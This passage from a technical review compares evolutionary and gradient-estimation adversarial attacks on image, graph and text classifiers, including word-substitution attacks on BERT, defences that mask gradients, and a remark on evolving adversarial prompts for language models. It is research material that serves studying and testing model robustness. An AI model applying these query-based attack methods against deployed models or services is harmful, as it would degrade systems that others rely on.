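and uses binary search to return to the boundary. With equal weights and equal spreads, this is HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal. EvolBA adds weights based on rank and learns a spread for each value, so its comparison with HopSkipJump mainly tests these additions.

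The test used 50 ImageNet photographs and searched all 150,528 values. These are the mean L2 distances:

| Network | EvolBA, 10,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 10,000 queries | EvolBA, 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.51 | 5.70 | 3.09 | 3.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 3.52 | 3.07 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 6.71 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.70 | 41.15 | 1.85 | 31.48 |

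HopSkipJump was ahead on three of the four networks at 10,000 queries. By 30,000 queries, EvolBA had overtaken it on two of them, by 6% and 9%. HopSkipJump's result on Inception-v3 is probably due to a fault in the set-up, because even the boundary attack reached 2.05 there.

Tajima and Ono claim that EvolBA finds smaller changes on images where earlier methods struggle. They report averages over all 50 images, without separating easy ones from hard ones, so we can't tell from their results whether this is true. They also chose EvolBA's settings by trying many values on VGG19, which may account for a lead of a few percent on that model.

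EvolBA did much better early on when it started from the original image with fine detail from a fractal pattern. On VGG19, its distance after 2,000 queries was 15.67, compared with 20.30 from a random start and 16.11 for HopSkipJump. By 30,000 queries, the two versions of EvolBA were almost equal, at 3.06 and 3.09. HopSkipJump started from random noise in this test and might have gained just as much from the fractal start.

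### A full population

Duwe and colleagues used a larger population with diagonal CMA-ES in an attack called DACES. To save queries, DACES first ranks the 23 candidates in each generation by their distance from the original, which requires no queries. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES queries only the closest candidate and assumes that the others fool the model too. Once a closest candidate fails to fool the model, DACES queries about six candidates per generation, and later all 23. This allows 80% more generations within the same query budget.

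DACES also starts at the original image instead of random noise. It widens its distribution in each generation until the model misclassifies one candidate, then minimizes the distance from the original.

The main test used 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. The score is the area under the curve of distance against queries, so an attack does well if it shrinks the change early. Areas are in thousands, and lower is better:

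| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 108 | 123 | 378 | 214 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 114 | 130 | 435 | 218 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 161 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 214 | 218 | 103 | 380 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.2 | 5.5 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 20.5 | 5.5 | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 20.2 | 6.3 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
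| CIFAR-100, ViT | 101.3 | 127.1 | 52.1 | 307.9 |

CGBA, like HopSkipJump, estimates the normal to the decision boundary. HopSkipJump beats the (1+1)-CMA-ES, the attack by Dong and colleagues, in every row of the table. DACES performed best on two of three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and CGBA on the third.

In Duwe and colleagues' results, DACES has the best average performance on ImageNet but comes third on CIFAR-100, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although they say it is best on both. On ImageNet, DACES searched a coarse grid, while HopSkipJump in its original form searches every value. On CIFAR-100, where the images are small, neither attack used a grid, and HopSkipJump's area was under a third of DACES's on all three convolutional networks and about a quarter or less on two of them. This suggests that much of DACES's lead on ImageNet comes from the grid. DACES may also have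 benefited from automatic tuning, since its rivals ran with their original settings.

DACES was also faster, taking 25 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 75 for CGBA and 300 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES, partly because a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once. It also did well on images where the other attacks did poorly. Taking the best result from any attack on each image gave an average distance of 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it.

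### Sign patterns and very small budgets

All the attacks so far shrink a change without fixing its pattern. Under an L-infinity bound, an attacker can instead fix the size of the change to each input value and search only over the signs. RayS does this by measuring how strongly it must apply a pattern of pluses and minuses to change the label. It starts with all pluses and, like SignHunter, flips smaller and smaller blocks of signs, but it keeps a flip if the new pattern changes the label at a lower strength.

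Suppose the label changes once $3\delta_1 + 3\delta_2 - 2\delta_3 - 2\delta_4$ reaches 20. If all four perturbation signs are plus, the sum rises by 2 for each unit of strength, so the attacker needs a strength of 10. Flipping the last two signs makes the sum rise by 10 per unit, so a strength of 2 is enough. RayS never estimates a normal to the decision boundary, so it is closer to random search than to HopSkipJump.

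*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which starts from a better pattern. It builds this pattern without queries by measuring how much each spatial frequency varies across blocks of the original image, drawing random noise with the same frequency profile, and keeping only the signs. The search then flips runs of equal signs together instead of cutting the image into equal blocks.

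On ResNet-50, the typical starting pattern fooled the model at a strength of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for all pluses in ADBA, an improved version of RayS. These are the success rates on 200 photographs at the usual bound of 0.05:

| Query budget | DPAttack, fixed block size | ADBA | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 50 | 51.5% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 62.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
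| 1,000 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 20.5% |

The success rates for DPAttack are slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues used the block size that scored best on average across these budgets. A version that chooses the block size during the attack uses about 15 queries to do so, but then does as well or better, with a 55% success rate at 50 queries. HopSkipJump's success rate barely rises between 100 and 5,000 queries, which is odd for an attack that keeps shrinking the change it makes to the input.

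Another test on a vision transformer varied the starting pattern and the search separately. With 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images whether it started from all pluses or from the new frequency-based pattern. The new search, which groups the signs into runs, also succeeded on 75.5% from all pluses, where there is only one run, but on 85.5% from the frequency-based pattern. The new search therefore helps only with the new starting pattern.

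DPAttack's lead at 10 or 20 queries doesn't show that it learns much from labels, because the comparison leaves out random stripes, a simple baseline that also needs only labels. When Lapid and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 under a slightly tighter bound, random stripes fooled it on half of their images within 13 queries. The two studies used different images and possibly different versions of the network, but a fair test at very small budgets should include this baseline.

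### When estimating the normal repays its cost

GeoDA relies on the estimated normal, SurFree uses no normal, and CGBA combines an estimated normal with a search. A study summarized in ScioWire's *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* compares the three and derives the minimum number of estimation queries CGBA needs for its expected distance to fall below SurFree's when both use the same total number of queries.

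The geometry of a flat boundary explains why such a minimum exists. *CGBA* (2023) describes a search along a semicircle between the original image and the current boundary point, in a plane that contains the estimated normal. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the closest point to the original in that plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. Let $D$ be the current distance, $h$ the shortest possible distance, $n$ the true normal and $v$ the new direction in the plane, at right angles to the current one. The search then gives

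$$\left(\frac{h}{D_{\text{new}}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{h}{D}\right)^2 + (n \cdot v)^2$$

While the attacker is still far from the shortest distance, a random direction adds about $1/d$ on average, and a direction estimated from $N$ labels adds about $0.64N/d$. If the search in the plane takes $b$ queries either way, estimation gives more progress per query when

$$N > \frac{b}{0.64\,b - 1}$$

Two labels are enough for estimation to catch up on this measure when the search takes ten queries, but the attacker needs eight when it takes two. If the search takes only one query, estimation never catches up.

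A (1+1)-ES avoids the binary search by testing one finished candidate per query. At its best step length, it adds between $0.17/d$ and $0.40/d$ per query on the same boundary. The lower figure applies if every step starts exactly on the boundary, and the upper one if exact distances to the boundary were available. An attacker who estimates the normal from 100 queries and then uses ten more for the binary search adds $0.58/d$ per query.

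Estimation therefore does better in this model, but not by much. The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the total progress, so making four times as much progress per query only halves the distance. Under the model, tripling the number of queries should also reduce the distance by a factor of 1.73. In Tajima and Ono's test, going from 10,000 to 30,000 queries reduced HopSkipJump's distance by factors of 1.74, 1.90 and 1.85 on the three networks where it worked properly.

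The calculation leaves out the delay while each normal is estimated. An attacker who spends 100 queries on an estimate makes no progress until all 100 are done, and Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), in *SurFree*, note the resulting plateaus in the curves of competing attacks. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, SurFree's distance fell faster than GeoDA's, most clearly in the first 750 queries. In the ImageNet tests by Duwe and colleagues, Triangle Attack, which like SurFree uses no normal, led on the two standard ResNets up to about 3,000 queries. CGBA led from 2,000 queries on VGG-16 and throughout on the vision transformer.

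An attacker with only a few hundred queries will usually do better without a gradient estimate, but with several thousand, the estimate is normally worth the queries it uses, especially if the image is small or the attacker searches a coarse grid. The shape of the boundary can reverse this, and an attacker who sees only labels can't tell beforehand which kind of boundary the target has. CGBA had the smallest area on VGG-16 and the vision transformer but the largest on both standard ResNets, where even the (1+1)-CMA-ES did better.

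## Experiments on text, graphs and sparse changes

An attacker who swaps words in a sentence or adds links to a network can't make the tiny changes that gradient estimation relies on, and even the true gradient is a less reliable guide. In *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), one of the clearest successes for evolutionary search, a genetic algorithm did more damage to models that classify the nodes of a network than a leading attack that follows the model's true gradients. On text, though, genetic algorithms have usually done worse than simpler searches that test one word at a time.

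### What the gradient misses

In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A graph neural network predicts a paper's subject from the words in that paper and in the papers linked to it. An attacker can flip an edge, which means adding a missing one or removing an existing one.

To use a gradient, the attacker has to pretend that an edge can be partly present. Let $a$ run from 0 (no edge) to 1 (an edge), and suppose the loss depends on it like this:

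$$L(a) = 2a - 3a^2$$

The slope at $a = 0$ is 2, so an attacker following the gradient would add the edge. But adding the whole edge lowers the loss from 0 to −1. The loss is highest at $a = 1/3$, which isn't a valid choice because an edge must be either present or absent.

Flipping several edges at once causes another problem. For two missing edges, let the loss be

$$L(a, b) = a + b - 3ab$$

Adding either edge alone raises the loss by 1, as the gradient predicts, but adding both lowers it by 1. The gradient at the starting point doesn't capture this interaction because it measures each edge's effect separately.

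Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for both problems in CoraML, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers, and found several cases of each for every paper. They don't report what share of edges have these problems, so the examples don't show how much the errors weaken an attack.

An attacker who can only query the model usually can't submit a fraction of an edge or a point halfway between two words. The attacker can still flip one whole edge and measure how the model's output changes. This gives the true effect of that flip, which the gradient may get wrong, but like the gradient, it misses interactions between flips. It also takes one query per flip, so testing every pair of papers in CoraML would take 3,946,645 queries.

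### How EvA searches a graph

In the CoraML tests, the attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on 281 test papers. The budget is a share of the edges that touch those papers, so 10% allows roughly 150 flips.

EvA numbers every pair of nodes and stores each candidate as a list of pairs to flip. The fixed length of the list keeps every candidate within the budget. One generation goes as follows:

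1. Apply each of 1,024 lists to the original graph and query the model on the results.
2. Score each list by the model's accuracy on the papers under attack, where lower is better.
3. Keep the best lists. To choose a parent for each remaining place, draw two lists at random and take the better one.
4. Cut two parents at 30 random points and build a child from alternate pieces.
5. Replace each entry of the child with a new pair, with a probability of 1%.

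Crossover can pass on flips that work together. Joining the first half of (12, 55, 301, 478) to the second half of (7, 90, 233, 610) gives (12, 55, 233, 610). The child inherits both 12 and 55, which helps if those flips do damage only in combination.

Mutation only draws new pairs in which at least one paper is under attack and still correctly classified, because changing the prediction for a paper that is already misclassified gains nothing. The other paper can already be misclassified, since linking to it can help get the first one misclassified too.

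### EvA against true gradients

The main rival, PRBCD, is a 2021 attack by Geisler and colleagues with full access to the model. It lets edges be partly present, computes the true gradient for 500,000 possible edges at a time, and finally samples whole edges from the result. These are the accuracies it and EvA left on CoraML against a standard two-layer graph network, which scored 81.1% before any attack:

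| Budget | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 15% | 52.7% | 37.7% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, across their experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. On many of the models, a budget of around 5% was enough to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges.

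They also argue that an attack with estimated gradients can at best match PRBCD, which uses exact gradients. This seems likely but isn't certain, since measuring the effect of a whole flip can be more accurate than differentiating a partial one. The estimator they discuss doesn't scale to graphs of even a few thousand nodes, so nobody has tested the argument on graphs as large as the larger ones here.

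On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, PRBCD did slightly better than plain EvA, reducing accuracy to 66.3% with a 1% budget, compared with 66.9% for EvA. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the target papers into 98 groups and attacked one group after another, EvA reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Grouping also helped PRBCD considerably, so a comparison in which only EvA used it would have exaggerated EvA's lead, but EvA stayed ahead.

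### Why an earlier genetic algorithm had lost

Dai and colleagues had already attacked graphs with a genetic algorithm in 2018, as a baseline for a method of their own, and gradient attacks soon overtook it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt a similar algorithm and changed its fitness and its mutation separately. These are the results on CoraML with a 10% budget, where PRBCD reached 58.51%:

| Fitness | Where mutation may place new edges | Accuracy after the attack |
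|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Anywhere in the graph | 76.86% |
| Cross-entropy | At papers still to be fooled | 68.75% |
| Accuracy | Anywhere in the graph | 48.32% |
| Accuracy | At papers still to be fooled | 41.99% |

Changing only the fitness function took the genetic algorithm from 18 points behind PRBCD to 10 points ahead. The mutation had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 8 points with the old fitness function and 6 with the new one.

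Cross-entropy does badly because the attacker can raise it by making wrong answers worse. Suppose there are two possible subjects, and the model gives the correct subject of one paper a probability of 10%. A flip that cuts this to 1% raises the loss by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, but the model was already wrong about that paper. Another flip that lowers the correct subject of a second paper from 60% to 45% fools the model, yet raises the loss by only 0.29. The first flip therefore raises cross-entropy about eight times as much as the second, even though only the second reduces accuracy.

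But using accuracy as the objective doesn't fully explain EvA's lead over PRBCD. PRBCD uses a margin loss designed to avoid this waste, and EvA did nearly as well with a margin loss as with accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima. That fits the problem of interactions, but the ablation doesn't test it.

The figure for the earlier algorithm is also a little uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists it as 68.75% at this budget, which is the result given above for the improved mutation. With either figure, the earlier algorithm did much worse than PRBCD.

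### One edge or several

If the interaction argument is right, gradients should do relatively well when the attacker may flip only one edge. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by attacking one paper at a time, with up to ten flips for each. PRBCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With ten flips, PRBCD still failed on 16 CoraML papers and EvA on two.

EvA's settings may have contributed to its poor result with one flip. A list with one entry has nothing to recombine, and a mutation rate of 1% changes only about ten of 1,024 children per generation. If the general settings applied, 500 generations would make about 6,100 random draws from the 2,809 edges that the target paper could have, and would miss about 11% of them. Testing every such edge once would take 2,809 queries. The test with one flip is therefore weak evidence about how gradients compare with a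 well-chosen search.

With a population of 1,024 over 500 generations, EvA makes 512,000 forward passes, while PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps. Each query returns predictions for all 281 papers under attack, so EvA averages about 1,800 queries per paper, but a service would still receive half a million altered graphs. EvA can evaluate many candidates together as one large graph, but this only saves time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many passes can be unrealistic.

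More computation probably wouldn't have let PRBCD catch up with EvA. In scaling tests, PRBCD barely improved with more steps or larger blocks of edges, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and more generations. EvA's result is therefore strong evidence of how far accuracy can fall, but weak evidence that evolutionary search saves queries.

### Swapping words

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, published in 2018, the same year as GenAttack, describes a genetic algorithm that changes a few whole words in a text. An attacker could also relax the text by treating each word as a point in an embedding, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues reject this approach because moving every word to a nearby one produces odd sentences.

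To mutate a text, the attack picks a random word and finds its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding adjusted to bring synonyms together. A language model then keeps the four that best fit the context. The attack tries each of these in the text and keeps the one that most raises the target label's probability. Crossover takes each word from one of two parents at random. With 60 candidates and 20 generations, a full search takes about 5,000 queries.

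The attack fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of texts while changing 14.7% of the words on average. On textual entailment, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded 70% of the time, in one case by replacing only "runner" with "racer". Volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label in 92.3% of responses.

The paper supports its use of a population by comparing it with a baseline that repeatedly applies the same mutation to one text. The baseline succeeded on 52% of reviews, but it was a weak comparison because it picked the words to change at random. A greedy attack that first identified which words mattered would have been a harder test.

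When the model returns only a label, the attacker can't tell which of the four words works best. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. It puts random synonyms into up to 30% of positions until the label changes, restores original words as long as the text still fools the model, and then improves the result with a genetic algorithm. Like the label-only attacks on images, it first finds an input that fools the model and then moves it closer to the original.

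### Simpler searches with the same substitutes

Studies of text attacks often changed both the search method and the list of permitted words, so it was hard to tell which had caused an improvement. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the permitted changes the same and compared only the search methods. The simplest method ranks each word by how much the score changes when an "unknown word" marker replaces it, then swaps the words in that order. Full greedy search tests every possible swap at each step, and beam search does the same from the eight best texts found so far.

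Particle swarm optimization is a population method close to evolutionary search, in which each candidate drifts towards its own best earlier version and the best one found by the whole population. Here are the success rates and mean queries against BERT, a language model trained here as a classifier, with one of the three sets of substitutes:

| Search | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Entailment |
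|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked words | 92.3%, 344 queries | 53.6%, 58 queries | 85.1%, 47 queries |
| Greedy | 93.2%, 3,668 queries | 78.6%, 214 queries | 87.3%, 77 queries |
| Beam, eight texts | 95.6%, 19,810 queries | 81.2%, 632 queries | 89.4%, 125 queries |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3%, 11,015 queries | 80.0%, 1,670 queries | 89.0%, 477 queries |
| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 queries | 82.4%, 2,039 queries | 89.1%, 398 queries |

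On the Yelp reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded less often than the ranked search and used 32 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one of the 15 combinations of model, texts and substitutes. When Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same query budget, both population methods trailed on the Yelp reviews and the film-review sentences.

On average, particle swarms needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search (excluding one extreme case) and had a success rate only 1.2 points higher. Almost all of the gain came from the long Yelp reviews, where it reached 7.6 points in one test, while on short texts the two methods were about equal. Long texts allow far more word combinations, so a swarm may find some that beam search misses.

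Yoo and colleagues also ranked the words by their true gradients, which requires full access to the model, but this worked poorly. With the substitutes in the table, the attack using gradient ranking fooled BERT on 77.6% of Yelp reviews, compared with 92.3% for the ranking based on queries. On the entailment task, gradient ranking reached 68.4%, while random order reached 82.6%.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the particle-swarm attack and compared it with the genetic algorithm. With synonyms as substitutes, the swarm scored higher in all six tests, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. Both methods had the same population size and number of rounds, but this does not ensure an equal query budget. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the swarm used more queries with those settings in 13 of 15 cases.

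The choice of substitutes mattered more than which of these two methods was used. On short film reviews, Zang and colleagues raised the success rate against one model from 73.0% to 79.2% by replacing the genetic algorithm with a swarm. Replacing the synonyms with words that share the same basic units of meaning raised it to 93.8%. The new list offered about 11 substitutes per word instead of three, so part of the gain came from a looser rule about which substitutes the attacker may use.

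Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, kept the substitutes of earlier attacks and replaced only the search. Their local search starts from the original text. At each step it tests every single-word change, including a return to the original word, and also tests undoing one swap while making another. It makes the best change and stops when nothing helps. Against the 2018 genetic algorithm, it had the following results:

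| Task | Genetic algorithm | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.63%, 2,257 queries | 99.33%, 665 queries |
| Entailment | 33.77%, 2,989 queries | 42.81%, 128 queries |

Local search also used fewer queries than particle swarms in all six tests and succeeded more often in five. Particle swarms used up to 12 times as many queries on short sentences, but 1.2 to 1.6 times as many on the longer film reviews.

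Researchers still use genetic algorithms on text. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present one called GAversary, whose mutation step takes replacement words from GloVe, a word embedding. They say this distinguishes it from earlier genetic algorithms, but the 2018 attack also took its candidate words from GloVe.

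Prompts to language models are also discrete. Dong and colleagues point out that evolutionary search has another advantage here, because its population can keep prompts that expose different failures, while a greedy search usually ends with one prompt. This helps a tester who wants a broad picture of a model's weaknesses, or who has to balance an attack's effectiveness against how conspicuous it is. These are good reasons to try evolutionary search, but they don't show that it needs fewer queries. The word-substitution experiments suggest that any such claim should be tested against a strong greedy search allowed the same number of queries.

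### Changing a few pixels

An attack that alters only a few pixels has to choose their positions, which are discrete, and their new colours. The gradient gives the effect of a slight change to each pixel, but these attacks usually make large changes. The one-pixel attack used differential evolution to choose both the positions and the colours.

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) uses a simpler evolution strategy with one parent. In each generation, the attack picks a small batch of random pixels and creates several children, each with different random colours for those pixels. The child with the lowest probability for the correct category becomes the next parent, even if it is worse than the old one. The attack has no step that restores a pixel, so an unhelpful choice usually uses up part of the pixel allowance permanently.

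With one pixel and 20 children per generation and a limit of 100 pixels, the attack can use at most about 2,000 queries. Fewer children would save queries, but the attacker would choose each colour less carefully and might reach the pixel limit before fooling the model.

Ilie and colleagues report that EvoBA needs fewer queries than SimBA and AutoZOOM and changes far fewer pixels than SimBA. But SimBA and AutoZOOM are designed to keep the L2 change small, so they can be expected to alter more pixels. The comparison can't show which search is better, because the attacks are designed for different tasks.

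Sparse-RS, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a random search like Square Attack. It is a closer comparison for EvoBA because it also limits the number of altered pixels. It keeps that number fixed, swaps some of the altered pixels for others, and accepts the swap if the loss improves. Unlike EvoBA, it can therefore drop a pixel that turned out to be useless.

SparseEvo (Vo et al., 2022) uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts with a second image that the model already misclassifies and evolves a binary mask that marks which of that image's pixels to copy into the original. For a 224 by 224 image, the mask has 50,176 entries, and the attack doesn't have to search for colours. A step along an estimated boundary normal would alter nearly every pixel, so an attacker who wanted a sparse change would have to discard most of the step.

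### What makes evolutionary search worth its queries

Discrete inputs make gradients less useful, but this helps evolutionary search only if greedy search also needs many queries. A sentence of nine words with three substitutes each has 27 possible single swaps, and testing them all takes fewer queries than evaluating one population of 60. In CoraML, about 750,000 possible edges touch the papers under attack, so one full greedy step would take more queries than EvA's entire run. This difference probably explains much of why evolutionary search did well on graphs and badly on short texts.

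Interactions between changes do not always favour a population-based search over local search. Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts for diminishing returns, which means that a swap never becomes more useful after other swaps, and found the property in only one. In one of their examples, a swap added 63% more to the target's probability after the attacker had changed another word. Local search still beat the genetic algorithm on texts with these interactions, perhaps because most of the interactions were mild and because local search could undo an early mistake. Interactions favour a population when they often reverse the value of a change, as in the example with two edges.

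Evolutionary search suits goals that have no gradient. In conformal prediction, for example, a model returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. Checking the guarantee involves sorting scores and applying a cut-off, which are awkward to differentiate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the guarantee by using the share of sets that contain the right label as the new fitness, and that share fell quickly as the budget grew. They had no gradient-based attack to compare with on this task, so the test is better evidence that evolutionary search is convenient than that it is superior.

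The fitness function still has to rank unsuccessful candidates. When EvA attacks a single paper, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so every unsuccessful candidate scores the same and selection has no basis for choosing among them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues went back to a margin loss in that case.

An evolutionary attack can check any rule about valid inputs without differentiating it, but its own operators may break the rule. Crossing two acceptable sentences can produce an unacceptable one, so Yoo and colleagues retried such crossovers up to 20 times before using a parent instead.

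Akhondzadeh and colleagues met the same difficulty when they barred any node from gaining more than half its original number of edges. EvA then repaired each child by favouring flips that were common in the population. On CoraML with a 15% budget, it still beat LRBCD, a gradient attack under the same rule, scoring 54.2% against 60.1% (lower is better). On PubMed, a larger network, LRBCD won with 56.8% against 61.0%. So many flips broke the rule on PubMed that a simpler repair, which replaced them with random edges, had filled the search with noise. Xu and colleagues could give broken PDF files the lowest fitness, but that works only if enough mutations leave a usable file.

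## Defended models and services in use

Some defences hide a model's gradient without making the model more robust. Gradient estimators have got past such defences by testing points far enough apart. Evolutionary search stalls on them if its steps are too small, although it has a reputation for being immune because it never uses a gradient.

### GenAttack on masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking, where the model has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The defence may include a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding. It may change the input at random, so the gradient differs between runs. Or it may pass the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, seven relied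 on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack, their genetic algorithm, against several defences that process the image before classifying it. Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimization (TVM) randomly drops half the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. They also attacked a network that had trained on adversarial examples made for other networks. All the attacks were targeted:

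| Images and defence | Bound | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, none | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, adversarial examples from other networks | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
| ImageNet, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
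| CIFAR-10, TVM | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |

GenAttack worked against every defence, but the defences made the attack harder. It used 3.5 times as many queries against bit-depth reduction on CIFAR-10, and against JPEG it needed a perturbation bound three times as large. Total variance minimization required 32 queries per candidate to average out its randomness. The network trained on adversarial examples isn't a test of gradient masking, because an attack that followed its true gradients succeeded on every image.

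Alzantot and colleagues conclude that many attacks based on gradient estimation can't be applied directly to non-differentiable defences. The only such attack they tried on these defences was ZOO, which succeeded on 8% of ImageNet photographs with bit-depth reduction and none with JPEG compression. But ZOO succeeded on only 18% without a defence. Bit-depth reduction also rounds brightness to 32 levels, about 0.03 apart, which would erase most of the 0.0001 changes ZOO makes to estimate gradients. A fairer test would have included the NES attack, which did almost as well as GenAttack on the undefended network.

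### Gradient estimators on the same kind of defence

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked a JPEG defence at the same quality setting with an estimator called SPSA. It works like the NES attack, except that its random directions consist of +1s and −1s instead of Gaussian numbers. With a bound of 2 brightness steps, the attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

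SPSA also worked against PixelDefend, which repeatedly adjusts an image towards the kind seen in training before classifying it. The long chain of adjustments makes the true gradient vanish. An attack computed on the undefended network left PixelDefend with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but SPSA cut that to about 10%. This test covered only 100 images because each query took a lot of computation.

SPSA's probes changed each value by 0.01, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 100 times ZOO's change and slightly more than the 2 intensity levels allowed in the final JPEG image. The attack used 8,192 random directions per step. At two queries per direction, its limit of 100 steps allows about 1.6 million queries, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. Uesato and colleagues therefore show that an estimator can get past masking, but not that it can do so with as few queries as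 GenAttack, whose JPEG test was targeted and used a much looser bound.

Their comparison on an undefended ResNet-50 is further evidence that ZOO was a poor representative of gradient estimation. With 2,048 samples per step, SPSA and the NES attack each reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, while a version of ZOO without its coarse grid reduced it to 43%.

Athalye and colleagues also got past JPEG compression and total variance minimization (TVM), but with full access to the model. They ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if its processing step left the image unchanged. For random defences, they averaged gradients over many runs. These results show that masking gradients didn't make the models robust, but an attacker limited to queries can't use the first method.

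A tester can use gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking, since an attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one that uses only the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under an attack using true gradients and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and the true-gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on another network, with 61.1% accuracy under true gradients and 64.9% under SPSA. Meunier and colleagues got the opposite result on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where two query attacks beat a 20-step gradient attack. That could be a sign of masking, or 20 steps may have been too few.

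### A loss shaped like a staircase

A simple example shows when each method stalls. Let the loss be $L(x) = \lfloor x \rfloor$, which means $x$ rounded down to a whole number. The loss rises by 1 per unit on average, but its slope is zero except at the jumps. An attacker starts at 0.5 and has to reach 1 to make any progress. The table compares a mirrored pair of probes at distance $h$ with a random Gaussian step of typical size $h$:

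| $h$ | Estimated slope | Chance that a random step improves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% |

Both methods fail with a width of 0.1 and work with a width of 2. Some of an image's many values usually lie close to a jump, so even narrow probes may get some response, but only from those values.

In a (1+1)-ES that counts ties as successes, three ties in a row raise the step size from 0.1 to 0.8, which is large enough to reach the next stair fairly often. If ties count as failures, the steps shrink and the search stays where it is. CMA-ES has a similar problem when all its candidates tie, because their ranking is arbitrary. Square Attack avoids small steps because it only moves values from one edge of the allowed range to the other.

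A defence can also make the loss misleading instead of flat. For example, $L(x) = 2\lfloor x \rfloor - x$ rises by 1 per unit overall but falls within each stair. At $x = 0.5$, a pair of probes at distance 0.1 gives a slope of −1, which points the attacker in the wrong direction. A (1+1)-ES with a step standard deviation of 0.1 also moves backward, because small backward steps improve the loss. It gets stuck near $x = 0$, since the next improvement is about ten standard deviations away. A pair of probes at distance 2 gives the correct overall slope of 1.

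### How noise and rounding affect a comparison

Suppose a defence adds random noise of typical size $s$ to every score, and the true scores of two candidates differ by $\Delta$. The noise in the difference has size $\sqrt2\,s$, so the worse candidate appears better with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the true difference is three times the noise, the comparison is wrong about 2% of the time. If they are equal, it is wrong 24% of the time, and if the difference is a tenth of the noise, 47%.

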